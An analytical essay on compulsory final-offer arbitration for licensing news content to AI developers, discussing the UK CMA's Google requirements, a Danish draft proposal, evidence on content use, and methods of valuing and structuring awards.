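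The government also expected the mechanism's existence alone to make parties negotiate sincerely. That seems optimistic for a publisher bargaining with Google now. In Australia, the Treasurer could designate a platform after 30 days' notice, and any registered publisher could then start the process. In Britain, Google would have to lose twice before facing an arbitrator and could stop the process at almost any point by improving its terms, so the threat of arbitration probably adds little to its settlement offers.

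The final-offer power also applies only to future transactions, which the Act defines to include the future performance of ongoing ones. A publisher therefore could not use it to recover payment for an archive that Google has already used in training.

### What Google must do for publishers instead

Under the June requirement, Google must let publishers keep content collected for search out of training and grounding, both in search features such as AI Overviews and in its other generative AI services. It may not punish publishers for doing so by demoting their ordinary search results or otherwise changing how they are displayed. It must also attribute content clearly and tell publishers how often users see and click on it in AI features.

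This partly solves the problem that made Google a special case, because a publisher can now keep its articles out of AI answers without disappearing from search. But a publisher that opts out alone is still in the position of the single newspaper in the Australian example. Google can ground its answers in another newspaper's reporting, and the one that withdrew loses whatever readers the AI feature was sending it. Some respondents told the CMA that the prominence of AI Overviews would leave publishers feeling unable to opt out. They wanted the regulator to speed up work on fair terms, including payment.

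The design of the controls also affects what publishers can sell. Many wanted separate controls for training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for particular tasks) and grounding, so that they could bargain over each. Google objected that publishers could then free-ride by allowing grounding to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes the product possible. After the consultation, the CMA added fine-tuning to the controls but did not require a separate control for every use or feature. Outside search, a single control covers both training and grounding. Google does not have to remove content already in its models, and it may still use open-source datasets that contain articles from publishers that have opted out.

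The CMA has moved more slowly on payment than it first suggested. Its June 2025 roadmap listed publishers' payment terms among the issues on which it would continue gathering evidence. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (January 2026), the CMA chose to wait 12 months to see what its first measures achieved before deciding whether to act on fair terms. The law firm Macfarlanes thought the CMA's choices arguably showed reduced ambition (*The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google*).

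The June decision softened this a little. The CMA said it would watch whether publishers could secure fair remuneration, treat deals with Google as one sign of this, and bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed. The timing makes a quick decision unlikely. Most of the requirement was due to take effect in early December 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to offer page-level controls over grounding. A year's wait from January 2026 would end before publishers had used the full set of controls. If the CMA wants a year of evidence with all the controls working, it will have to wait until 2028.

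### The Danish proposal

A two-page draft proposal sent to the Danish parliament's culture committee in 2025 would let a publisher start arbitration within months. It is titled *Forslag til obligatorisk bindende voldgifts-model i Danmark/EU* ("proposal for a compulsory binding arbitration model in Denmark/EU"). An accompanying paper, *Fri medier er en hjørnesten i det europæiske demokratiforsvar*, names the Australian, Canadian and British final-offer models as inspirations. Many of the draft's figures are in square brackets to show they are open to negotiation.

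| Stage | Time limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Voluntary negotiation without result | 3 months |
| Culture minister sets up the arbitration after a request | 1 month |
| Parties exchange information and submit proposals | 1 month |
| Ministry may submit its own proposal | 10 working days after the parties' deadline |
| Parties comment on the ministry's proposal | 5 working days |
| Decision | 10 days after the arbitrator receives the parties' proposals |
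| Payment | 14 days after the decision |

A party can apply to the minister on the same grounds that the Council of Europe's resolution later adopted, including a refusal to negotiate. It does not need the other side's consent, and both sides must take part. The minister appoints a chair, who may be a Supreme Court judge, and adds two expert members if the case matters greatly to the economy or society. Each party's proposal can be up to 20 pages long.

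When choosing between the proposals, the arbitrator must consider factors including the value of the content to the platform, the cost of producing it, the general interests of society and competition concerns. The parties normally split the cost of arbitration equally.

If the ministry takes no part, the decision comes a little over five months after talks begin, compared with about nine months from a publisher's notice under the Australian code. If the ministry does take part, the decision could fall due before its proposal arrives, because the arbitrator must decide within 10 days of receiving the parties' proposals and the ministry has 10 working days to submit its own. Counting the arbitrator's 10 days from the parties' last comments would fix this and bring the total to about six months.

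The ministry may submit a proposal only if the minister thinks both parties' proposals conflict with the public interest. Australia's panel could adjust an offer on similar grounds, but here the ministry's proposal is added to the other two. This could push the parties further apart than under the ordinary rule. In the earlier example of a licence with a median of $20m and a standard deviation of $4m, if both sides are sure that the ministry will propose exactly $20m, the publisher's best ask rises from about $25m to $26m and the developer's best offer falls from about $15m to $14m. Each side can be more ambitious because losing now means $20m instead of the other side's figure. The ministry's proposal would win about 55 per cent of the time, so the award would usually be the compromise that final-offer arbitration was meant to rule out.

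A more basic objection is that the minister who submits the third proposal also appoints the person who chooses among the three. A developer that lost to the ministry's figure could easily argue that the arbitrator was not independent, and would probably do so to resist enforcement. An independent body could appoint the panel, or the ministry could be limited to commenting on the parties' offers, as the ACCC was in Australia.

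A party that misses deadlines or breaks other rules faces a fine of up to 10 per cent of its gross turnover in Denmark, whereas Britain's Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. A developer with modest Danish revenue might therefore prefer the fine to the award. If it earned 500 million kroner a year in Denmark, the largest fine would be 50 million, half of what the publishers asked for in the first example. The draft does not say whether the arbitrator must accept the publishers' proposal when it is the only one, as Australia's panel would have to. Adding that rule would do more to prevent this than raising the fine.

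Either side can use the trigger, which may surprise the publishers who support it. A newspaper that had opted out of AI training and refused to discuss a licence would have "refused a request for negotiation", so a developer could take it to the minister. The arbitrator would then have to choose between two sets of licence terms. The accompanying paper proposes that developers may mine content only with the owner's active consent, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to submit to arbitration over the price. The Council of Europe's resolution has the same ambiguity, because it lets any negotiating party start arbitration. Australia let only publishers demand arbitration, and the British Act requires an offer from the designated firm but only invites one from the other side. A Danish law could solve the problem by letting owners refuse a licence altogether while barring developers from using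 content without one.

### The pilot and what followed

The expert group proposed something narrower in September 2025. It recommended examining whether compulsory arbitration could resolve rights disputes, and starting with a pilot for press publishers. Its members came from rights-holder organisations, the media association Danske Medier, two business federations, the Royal Danish Library and the technical and legal professions (Foged, 2025, *Report on copyright and AI*).

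Their reason was the same gap that OpenAI had exposed. According to the Rights Alliance's summary, voluntary mediation does not work, partly because a company faces no consequences for staying away. The pilot concerns agreements on distributing press publications through online services. That fits AI answers that reproduce parts of an article better than it fits training, so such a pilot might set prices for grounding and leave training to the courts. Authors, musicians and photographers would have to wait for its results. The summary describes mandatory arbitration but does not specify that the arbitrator must choose between final offers, so conventional arbitration would also fit.

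Danish politicians took up the idea but did not enact it. Three months before the expert report, a member of parliament, Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, asked about the purpose of the Australian model and the related British one. The culture minister's reply, *endeligt svar på spørgsmål 122* (Engel-Schmidt, 2025), described both but did not commit to either. In November 2025, while Denmark held the presidency of the EU Council, the minister presented the expert group's report to other European culture ministers in Copenhagen. *Declaration on the necessity of culture and media as a safeguard* (Foged, 2026) notes that press arbitration was one of two recommendations singled out as especially relevant for EU-wide rules. Electron Libre's *AI and copyright* reported that the presidency was drafting a paper on AI, licensing and the press publishers' right for the other member states.

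In December, the Danish culture ministry consulted on a bill to change the Copyright Licence Tribunal, which already settles some licensing disputes. According to Danske Medier's reply, *Høringssvar vedr. ændring af ophavsretsloven* (2026), the bill concerned how parties can have cases reviewed there. The expert group had suggested a larger role for the tribunal, which could resolve disputes under a collective licence extended to AI uses, but this suggestion is separate from the arbitration pilot.

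By 9 June 2026 Denmark had a new government, and publishers were still asking for arbitration. Danske Medier's open letter, *Åbent brev til den nye regering* (2026), called for access to binding arbitration between rights holders and global AI companies, and for a rule presuming that developers have used protected content. It also cited the publishers' own analysis, which found that Google's AI service sent none of its users to Danish media.

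### Size thresholds, group claims and small developers

A US news bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would have let publishers with fewer than 1,500 full-time employees bargain as a group with the largest platforms without breaking antitrust law, and demand final-offer arbitration if about six months of talks failed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate voted on neither, and the second lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. New Zealand's Labour government introduced a similar bill, the Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill, in 2023, with final-offer arbitration as the last stage after negotiation and mediation. The next government promised in July 2024 to pursue the bill with changes that brought it closer to Australia's code, then put it on hold while it waited to see what Australia did next.

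| Scheme | Companies covered | Who starts arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's 2021 code | Platforms the Treasurer designates | Registered publishers |
| UK Act of 2024 | Firms the CMA designates | The CMA, after two breaches |
| Danish proposal of 2025 | Services the EU has designated | Either party |
| US bill | Platforms with at least 50 million US users and a very large owner | Publishers with fewer than 1,500 employees |
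| Council of Europe resolution | No threshold | Any negotiating party |

The Danish draft covers "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act and "very large online platforms" under the Digital Services Act, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its examples include Facebook, Google Search and ChatGPT. But if coverage depends on EU designation, listing ChatGPT as an example does not bring it under the scheme, and the EU had not designated it when the draft appeared. Designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine would not literally satisfy the draft either, because the Digital Services Act treats those as a separate category. To cover AI services, a Danish law should cover them by name or set its own test.

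User numbers are also a poor measure of an AI developer's size. A company that sells its model to banks and software firms may have few direct users, though millions of people receive answers from the model through other companies' products. Staff numbers are worse, because an AI developer can become very valuable with fewer than 250 staff, which the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* counts as a small or medium-sized business. The British Act applies a turnover threshold of £25bn worldwide or £1bn in the UK, followed by a test of market power. This protects small firms well, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users and modest British revenue could stay outside the Act for years.

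Without any threshold, small developers could face compulsory arbitration on the same terms as OpenAI. Suppose a hearing costs each side 2 million kroner and a start-up building a Danish language model would owe about 500,000 for a newspaper's archive. By the earlier formula for the settlement zone, the start-up would pay up to 2.5 million to avoid the hearing. A single newspaper would lose money by going to arbitration, so the start-up might ignore its threat to do so. A collective organisation that expected to negotiate with many developers might go ahead anyway to build a reputation for following through, so the start-up would have to take its threat seriously.

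The expert group wanted to help those developing Danish language models work with rights holders, which suggests keeping small firms out of compulsory arbitration at first. But a full exemption could let a large company avoid arbitration by using a model or dataset built by an exempt firm, much as Google may still use open-source datasets that contain opted-out articles. The law could prevent this by making the company that offers the service to the public responsible for the content the service relies on, whoever did the training.

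Group claims shift the balance the other way and need their own rule. Publishers who agree on a price may be breaking competition law, which is why the American bill included an exemption and Australia let one representative bargain for many publishers. The Danish draft refers only to "the parties". DPCMO already licenses for most of the Danish press, so it could presumably act as a single party, but a group of local newspapers without such an organisation might not know whether it could file together. Section 38 of the British Act covers a transaction between the designated firm and a third party, so a group would probably have to present a joint licence as one transaction. A group claim helps a small developer because the developer faces one case over the whole Danish press instead of dozens.

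## Gathering evidence and valuing content used by AI

Whether a case covers one newspaper or the whole Danish press, an arbitrator can't compare the two offers without knowing which works the developer copied, whether it used them for training or grounding, how often it used them, and what the resulting service earned. No single party has all of this information.

| Fact | Who holds it | What could release it |
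|---|---|---|
| Which works went into training | The developer, or whoever built its datasets | The EU's AI Act, but only as a public summary |
| How often answers draw on an article | The developer, and any broker that sold it the page | An information request in arbitration; for Google in Britain, its new duty to report views and clicks |
| Revenue from those answers | The developer | An information request in arbitration |
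| Visits and income the owner has lost | The owner | An information request in arbitration |
| Prices in other licences | The parties to each licence | Canada's Online News Act, for news deals with platforms |

A publisher's server logs record which bots visited but not how the pages were later used, and even the visits can be hard to interpret. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports that tens of thousands of distinct bots try to scrape the magazine publisher People Inc.'s sites every day. At the Financial Times, one trial account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses. Brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily also crawl the web and sell the pages, often to AI developers, so a developer can use an article without its own bot visiting the publisher's site. A disclosure order should therefore cover what the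 developer bought from brokers as well as what it crawled itself.

Content use is easier to trace in grounding than in training, because the developer can log each page that the assistant fetches. A developer may know which files went into a training run, but it has no record of which articles influenced which later answers, so it can't directly measure how often the model uses an article. The summary that the EU's AI Act requires may show that a newspaper's site was in the training data, but not what its articles contributed to the model.

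The arbitrator could rely on monthly counts of how often the assistant retrieved and cited each web address, together with the revenue from the service, without reading users' conversations. An independent auditor could check the counts against the logs. The publisher needs the counts before it names its figure, because it cannot change the figure later. The Danish draft gives the parties one month both to exchange information and to submit their proposals, which seems short for a first request covering billions of answers.

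### Prices in other licences

Copyright tribunals often start from what others have paid. Eisenach (2023), in *Meta and the News*, describes this as the willing buyer/willing seller test, which looks for the price that two well-informed parties would agree on if neither had to make a deal. American law prescribes the test for some music royalties, and British and Australian tribunals use versions of it. Eisenach, an economist at the consultancy NERA whose paper Meta helped to fund, prefers it to pricing from production costs because it reflects what real buyers and sellers thought a deal was worth. The arbitrator has to adjust the price if the earlier deal involved different content, parties, countries or uses, or if one side had no real choice but to accept it.

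AI licences fit this test badly. Publishers are not well informed, because they usually sign without seeing usage data, and the deals that become public may not be typical. *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (Stratton, 2025) counts about fifty publicly reported licences for language models, as well as nearly 4,000 agreements that Dow Jones had made with news publishers and an unknown number of secret deals. Stratton, a former lawyer for the American book publishers' association, argues that developers have a reason to keep licences few and private. American fair-use law considers the effect on the market for a work, so a visible market in training licences weakens a developer's defence. Some developers call their contracts "access agreements", perhaps for that reason.

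Besides hiding the price, non-disclosure agreements often cover how the parties calculated it, according to Brattle, a consultancy that has studied news payments. Even a reported price can mislead. *Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023) cites a report that the New York Times would receive about $100m from Google over three years, but the agreement also covered content distribution and subscriptions, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the money was for articles.

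An arbitrator would also have to adjust the price of a comparable deal to remove the effect of legal risk. Suppose another newspaper licensed its archive for $10m when both sides thought there was an even chance that a court would require a licence. If the statute tells the arbitrator to assume that the developer needs one, the equivalent price is about $20m. But if $4m of the $10m settled a claim over past copying, only $6m was for the licence, and the equivalent price is $12m. To make these adjustments, the arbitrator needs the whole contract and probably some evidence of what the parties thought of their chances in court.

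Canada's Online News Act offers one way round the secrecy by requiring platforms and publishers to disclose the terms of their deals to the broadcasting regulator within 15 days of agreement. A similar rule for AI licences could give an arbitrator a confidential set of prices. The set would take time to become useful, and it would be small if few developers were signing.

### Payment per use

Usage-based payment avoids the need to find a similar newspaper with a similar contract. Early schemes charged AI companies for each page a bot crawled. Pachal reports that the market has since moved towards paying only when content contributes to an answer. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, made that change in July 2026, and Google and Microsoft are testing similar models.

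Licensing fees depend heavily on whether a developer pays for every page its AI retrieves or only for the pages it uses. Pachal cites research by the firm AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15 per cent of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. At the same price per page, paying for every retrieved page would cost nearly seven times as much as paying only for the pages used.

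Developers can reasonably object to paying for pages that turned out to be useless, but an uncited page may still have shaped the answer. Pachal points to an Ahrefs study of 1.4 million prompts, which found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background on a topic but rarely cites it. Tying payment to citations would also let developers pay less by citing less.

The arbitrator also needs a price for each use. Exa charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text, but People Inc.'s chief innovation officer complains that such brokers take the content for free. The price therefore mostly reflects the cost of finding and delivering a page, with little or nothing for the cost of writing it. It is better evidence of a lower limit on the pages' value than of their market price, since a developer that pays it presumably thinks they are worth at least that much.

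### What the AI would lose without the content

A more direct approach is to remove the content and see how much worse the AI becomes. For grounding, the developer can put the same questions to its assistant with and without a publisher's pages and have people compare the answers. This test is fairly cheap, but it only measures quality. The arbitrator still has to decide how many users would pay less or leave because some answers got worse.

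Removing one publisher at a time also undervalues publishers that can replace each other. In the earlier example of Google and two newspapers, removing either newspaper costs Google A$5m, so this method values the two at A$10m in total, although together they add A$60m. The Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory, corrects this by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. The first newspaper to join adds A$55m and the second adds A$5m, so each is valued at the average, A$30m, for a total of A$60m. Google and the newspapers would still have to bargain over how to divide the A$60m.

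The calculation grows quickly with the number of sources, and an answer that draws on ten pages has 1,024 combinations to compare. *MaxShapley* (2025), which credits the sources behind AI answers, notes that Shapley methods typically need repeated trials. *AME* (2026) extends the idea to everyone who contributes to an AI product, including data providers, model developers and prompt engineers. Its tests mainly covered image generation, and its payment incentives have worked only in simulations. Neither method is yet a safe basis for a binding award.

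The best evidence on how replaceable news is comes from Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, a working paper led by a Microsoft researcher. They used a language model to split articles into single facts and comments, matched facts across outlets, and recorded when each outlet published them. They then examined answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between the United States and Iran in summer 2026. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each cited news fact. Only 27 per cent of the facts and comments in the answers came from a single publisher.

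Those figures depend on considering all the news coverage. When the researchers looked only at the pages retrieved for each question, 86 per cent of the cited material seemed to have one source. A developer's own retrieval log would therefore make a publisher look much harder to replace than it is, so developers have reason to bring wider evidence to a hearing. The war also received unusually heavy coverage. A local paper's report on a council meeting might have no second source at all.

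Mobius and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the money. If all publishers of a fact shared its value equally, established outlets with large newsrooms would receive 42 per cent of the total. If all the value went to the first publisher, those outlets would receive 46 to 50 per cent. Paying only the first publisher rewards original reporting, but it also concentrates the money among a few large outlets. Both rules divide a sum that has already been set, so they would be more useful to a collective organisation sharing out an award than to an arbitrator deciding its size. They also need a shared index of who published what and when, and Mobius and colleagues say that no measurement system detailed enough exists yet.

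Removal tests are even harder for training, because a developer would have to retrain the model without one owner's work, at great expense, and might find no measurable difference. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. An archive of a million articles averaging 1,000 tokens would hold a billion tokens, or 0.5 per cent of the smallest of these sets and 0.005 per cent of the largest. If a developer shared $1bn among all owners by volume, the archive would earn $5m with the smallest set and $50,000 with the largest.

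Professional writing is probably more important than its volume suggests, since developers filter out much of the web. Stratton calculates that licences with fifteen news groups would cover about 10 to 13 per cent of the web addresses in three datasets of training text. That supports a high value for the news industry as a whole, but an arbitrator could not determine from it what one newspaper's share is worth, or whether a model trained on other text could have learned the same things.

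Some American copyright scholars argue that the law should focus on content whose loss would harm models. On this view, a licensing scheme should apply only if the content is valuable for training, the producer would rationally withdraw it without payment, and bargaining costs too much for the two sides to reach a deal. A specialist forum run by a few people could meet all three conditions. It may hold knowledge that exists nowhere else, and a modest fall in advertising income could close it. A large newspaper with subscribers would keep publishing anyway, so its decision to block AI bots is a bargaining tactic. The payment would cover what a source like the forum needs to stay open, such as hosting, moderation and a few staff.

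This explains well why some small sources deserve attention, but it doesn't help much in setting the price of a newspaper's licence. A newspaper can deny its articles to an AI service while still publishing for its readers, so the service can lose fresh reporting even when the newspaper is thriving. Copyright also doesn't limit payment to owners who are about to give up. The statute has to specify the scheme's purpose, because an arbitrator could award a large newspaper nothing if the aim is to keep information available, whereas the newspaper's survival is irrelevant if the aim is to pay owners for use.

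### What the owner lost or spent

An arbitrator could instead ask how much income the owner lost because of the AI service. Mobius and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that users clicked through to a website on 8 per cent of Google searches with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of searches without one. They clicked a link in the summary on only 1 per cent of searches that had one. A publisher can multiply its estimated lost visits by its advertising income per visit, and both figures are easier to check than what an answer is worth to an AI developer.

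It is hard to know who would otherwise have visited. People may see summaries mostly on simple questions, where they would have clicked less anyway. A person who asks an assistant about a local election might have visited another newspaper, or none. The method also favours developers that use content in ways the owner never sold. An archive of old technical articles with few readers has little traffic to lose, even if an assistant draws on it every day. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions may lose far more than the advertising on one page when a reader stops visiting.

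Production cost is easy to document but is a poor measure of value. An investigation that cost $200,000 might support a few hundred AI answers, while a rewritten press release that cost $50 might support a million. A newsroom's spending also serves readers, advertisers and other licensees, so the arbitrator would have to decide how much of it the AI developer should bear. Cost is more useful for checking whether an offer is too low. If a developer's offer would not cover its share of the source's running costs, the source may not be able to keep producing content to license.

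### How two studies of news reached opposite answers

The remaining method gives the owner a share of the revenue its content helps produce. Economists have already disagreed about this method in the dispute over news on Google and Facebook, and their two estimates show how much expert evidence could differ in an AI case.

Holder and colleagues estimated what Google and Facebook would owe American publishers each year if Congress passed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act. For Facebook, they started from about $29bn in US advertising revenue. Survey data suggested that users spent 13.2 per cent of their Facebook time on news, so the researchers attributed about $3.8bn of the revenue to news and allocated half of that, $1.9bn, to publishers.

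The estimate for Google Search was based on a Swiss survey by the consultancy FehrAdvice. The survey suggested that at least half of searches were for information, and that news publishers met 70 per cent of the demand in those searches. This tied 35 per cent of searches, or about $21bn of revenue, to news. Half of that revenue, with some allowance for a higher share of information searches, came to between $10bn and $12bn. The total for both companies was $11.9bn to $13.9bn a year.

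They justified the 50-50 split with past royalty agreements in the media industry and with the economics of bargaining, where an even division is a common result when two parties create value together. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, partly funded two of the four.

Eisenach concluded that Meta owed publishers nothing more than they already received. He cited Meta's internal data showing that posts with links to news articles made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. He argued that without news, users would look at other posts and see the same advertisements, because Facebook targets them by user rather than by article. He therefore put Meta's willingness to pay for news at zero in most cases.

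In his view, publishers were the ones who gained. A Deloitte study supported by Google had valued web traffic at about 10 per cent of European publishers' revenue. Facebook supplied 10 to 15 per cent of that traffic, so its referrals were worth about 1 to 1.5 per cent of revenue.

| Facebook in the US, per year | Holder and colleagues | Eisenach |
|---|---|---|
| News as a share of use | 13.2% of users' time | Under 3% of the feed |
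| Advertising revenue alongside news | $3.8bn | Under $0.9bn, if applied to the same total |
| If news disappeared | Facebook would lose substantial value and revenue | Users would switch to other posts |
| Extra payment due to publishers | $1.9bn | None |

The even split explains little of the gap, though it gets most of the attention. If publishers received 30 per cent instead, Holder and colleagues' figure for Facebook would fall from $1.9bn to $1.2bn. The measure of how much news people see matters more. With Eisenach's 3 per cent and the same even split, Facebook would pay at most about $440m. Australia's competition regulator found that 8 to 14 per cent of Google searches there produced a box of top news stories. Using that range instead of 35 per cent would also cut Google's payment, to about $2.4bn to $4.2bn. Holder and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but think users' demand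 for news is more relevant.

The largest disagreement is over what would happen if Facebook carried no news. Holder and colleagues treat news as a "must-have" that Facebook would rather pay for than lose, so they divide all the revenue earned alongside it. Under the bargaining theory behind the even split, however, the two sides divide only what they gain by dealing with each other. If users without news would spend most of that time on other posts, and Facebook would still show them advertisements, the gain is much smaller than $3.8bn. Meta's decision to block news in Canada in 2023 rather than pay is also hard to reconcile with the "must-have" assumption. Their estimate for Facebook is therefore probably too high.

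Eisenach's estimate has its own weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check Meta's internal data, and counting links misses the discussions that news starts. He also treats publishers' willingness to post on Facebook for free as evidence that the exchange is fair. But each publisher gains readers by posting, whatever the others do, even if all of them would do better by refusing together, so their posts do not show that publishers as a group receive a fair share.

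Only the platforms had the user data needed to settle the question. Holder and colleagues describe an ideal experiment in which a randomly chosen group would use a version of the platform without news, and researchers would compare profits. They considered this impractical, partly because advertisers would have to choose between the two versions. That problem doesn't arise for an AI assistant funded by subscriptions. An arbitrator could reasonably ask a developer to run such a test for a few weeks, or to explain why it had not.

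In a newspaper article that December, Mateen, Tabakovic and colleagues (2023) suggested that publishers could also use their method to learn how large language models use their content. The method cannot detect use, which still requires the developer's logs, but it can help to divide the revenue once the logs are available. The assumption about substitution would also change, because an assistant needs some reporting to answer a question about yesterday's election well, whereas a Facebook user who finds no news can look at a friend's photographs. The press as a whole is therefore closer to a must-have for an AI assistant than it was for Facebook. A single newspaper usually is not a must-have, so DPCMO could argue for a higher revenue share than any of its members could alone.

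### One publisher, $2m or $20m

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant earns $10bn a year from 100 billion answers, 400 million of which draw on a publisher's articles. At an average of 10 cents an answer, the articles contribute to answers worth $40m. The publisher also estimates that it has lost 100 million visits worth 2 cents each.

| Method | Calculation | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|
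| Broker's price for pages used | 400m pages at $1 per 1,000 | $0.4m |
| Owner's lost traffic | 100m visits at $0.02 | $2m |
| Broker's price for pages retrieved | About 2.7bn pages at $1 per 1,000, if 15% reach an answer | $2.7m |
| 10% share of revenue | 10% of $40m | $4m |
| 50% share of revenue | 50% of $40m | $20m |

Each line depends on an assumption that the other side can attack. The figure of a hundred million lost visits assumes one lost visit for every four answers. Pew's click figures differ by only seven visits per hundred searches, which would give 28 million lost visits and a loss of $0.56m. The publisher could reply that an assistant replaces the whole search, including the results page on which Pew's users were still clicking. The revenue figure assumes that an answer about the news earns as much as any other, although subscribers may be paying mainly for help with programming.

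Suppose that the developer offers $3m and the publisher asks for $15m. The midpoint is $9m, so the developer wins if the arbitrator bases the award on lost traffic or a 10 per cent share, and the publisher wins if the arbitrator bases it on a 50 per cent share. An arbitrator who accepts the revenue method only has to decide whether the share should be above or below 22.5 per cent, which gives a payment of $9m. The publisher can lower this threshold by asking for less.

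| Publisher's ask, if the developer offers $3m | Midpoint | Revenue share above which the publisher wins |
|---|---|---|
| $8m | $5.5m | 13.75% |
| $15m | $9m | 22.5% |
| $25m | $14m | 35% |

The parties face a harder problem, because they must name their figures without knowing which method the arbitrator will use. If some arbitrators would start from $4m and others from $20m, the situation is the same as in the earlier example with two camps of arbitrators. Neither side could predict the award by gathering more evidence on the value of its own preferred method.

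Better usage data can still decide the case. The table of payments credits the publisher with the whole content share of every answer it helped to ground. If the logs show that each answer drew equally on five sources, the publisher's part of the revenue is $8m, not $40m. A 50 per cent share for content owners would then give it $4m, and it would have to ask for less than $5m to beat the developer's $3m offer. An ask of $15m would lose even if the arbitrator gave content owners all the revenue, because $8m is closer to $3m. If the publisher's articles had been the only source for every answer, it could have asked for almost $37m and still won at a 50 per cent share. A publisher that has to submit its offer before it sees the logs cannot know which case it is in, while the developer can.

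## Setting the rules for offers and awards

An arbitrator might conclude from the usage logs that a publisher's articles are worth about $20m a year to an AI assistant. Whether that is a fair price depends on the other terms. It is too low if the developer may also train its next model on the archive, and too high if the developer must delete everything after twelve months. A scheme therefore needs rules on which terms belong in an offer, and on whether the arbitrator chooses between two complete contracts or decides each term separately.

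### What an AI licence settles besides the price

| Term | What an offer needs to specify |
|---|---|
| Uses allowed | Training, fine-tuning or grounding, and in which products |
| Duration | How long the developer may fetch new articles |
| Attribution | Whether answers name the source and link to it |
| Retention and deletion | What the developer must erase when the licence ends |
| Audit | Who may check the developer's usage logs, and how often |
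| Exclusivity | Whether the publisher may license other developers, or the developer may use other publishers |
| Liability | Who pays if the publisher did not own part of the archive, or if an answer garbles an article and defames someone |

Regan Smith, general counsel of the American publishers' association News/Media Alliance, says in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* (2025) that developers may be reluctant to accept strict limits on use, and that some try to avoid the legal question by licensing only "access to" the works. An arbitrator who receives an offer of $15m for "access" cannot tell whether it covers training. The simplest remedy is a rule that each offer must list the permitted uses and that the developer gets no right to any others.

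The terms also affect one another. A developer can erase its stored copies when a two-year grounding licence ends, but it cannot easily remove an archive from a model it has already trained. A grant of training rights therefore outlasts the contract's stated duration.

A government could reduce the number of disputed terms by writing some of them into the scheme. Smith warns that a mandated structure could fix the terms of AI licences before the market has matured. She represents publishers that already sign voluntary deals, but her point is good where the technology is still changing. A standard audit clause would probably remain useful, while a fixed list of permitted uses could be out of date within a couple of years.

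### Choosing a package or deciding each term

In a package decision, the arbitrator picks one side's complete set of terms. Suppose the arbitrator would prefer a grounding-only licence at $20m a year and counts granting training rights as a $3m error. The developer offers $15m and wants training rights. The publisher asks for $24m and refuses to grant them. The arbitrator adds up the errors in each package, which come to $8m for the developer's and $4m for the publisher's, and picks the publisher's because its total is smaller.

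| Package | Price error | Training error | Exclusivity error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: $15m with training rights | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Publisher: $24m, grounding only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Publisher: the same, plus exclusivity | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The publisher wins with the plain package. If it also demands that the developer use no rival newspaper's articles, and the arbitrator counts this demand as a $5m error, the publisher's total error rises to $9m and the developer wins. The arbitrator then has to impose training rights that they thought the developer should not have, and the publisher receives $15m instead of $24m.

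The publisher could have won by asking for less than $23m with the exclusivity demand, or almost $28m without it. Similarly, to beat the plain $24m package, the developer needs to offer more than $16m without training rights or more than $19m with them. In a package decision, each extra a side wants thus counts against it by the amount the arbitrator thinks the extra is worth. This usefully restrains demands if the parties can estimate that amount. A publisher that thought exclusivity would count as $2m would have expected a total of 6 and thought its offer was safe.

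The result can also depend on how the arbitrator calculates which offer is closer to market value. Suppose the publisher offers training rights for a total of $27m. An arbitrator who adds errors counts 7 for the price and 3 for the training rights, which makes 10, and the developer's $15m package wins with 8. Another arbitrator might decide that training rights justify $3m more and compare both prices with $23m. The publisher is then $4m away and the developer $8m away, so the publisher wins. Thompson (2019), in *Final Offer Arbitration (FOA) as a merger remedy*, raises this problem by asking what "closest" to market value means when the offers are contracts. The scheme should settle the method before anyone makes an offer.

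In term-by-term arbitration, the arbitrator chooses one side's proposal on each point. In the exclusivity example, that gives $24m, no training rights and no exclusivity, which is much closer to what the arbitrator wanted. But terms chosen separately may not fit together. Suppose the arbitrator thinks the licence should cover both grounding and training, and that the two are worth $22m. The publisher asks for $18m for grounding alone, and the developer offers $16m for both. The arbitrator picks the developer's proposal on uses and the publisher's on price. The publisher then has to license both uses for the $18m it asked for grounding alone.

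Stevens warned against having the arbitrator choose between whole packages, because both might be extreme and unworkable. Powers argues for packages. In his model of a dispute over two sums of money, each side's best package is moderate on both sums. The award also varies more than it would if the arbitrator decided each sum separately, which should give cautious parties more reason to settle.

His formulas support only part of this. Suppose the two sides can predict the grounding fee with a standard deviation of $2m and the training fee with a standard deviation of $10m. Suppose also that an arbitrator who favours a high grounding fee tends to favour a high training fee, with a correlation of 0.5.

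| Invented case, in $m | Separate decisions | Package decision |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's distance from the median grounding fee | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Each side's distance from the median training fee | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Standard deviation of the total award | 13.6 | 14.0 |

When the arbitrator must choose between whole packages, both sides make more moderate offers on training and much less moderate ones on grounding. The arbitrator in the model squares each offer's departure from the fee it considers fair, so two medium-sized departures count for less than one large one with the same total, and each side spreads its departures evenly across the two fees. If the median grounding fee were $8m, the developer would offer $1m and the publisher would ask for $15m, even though neither had much doubt about the right figure.

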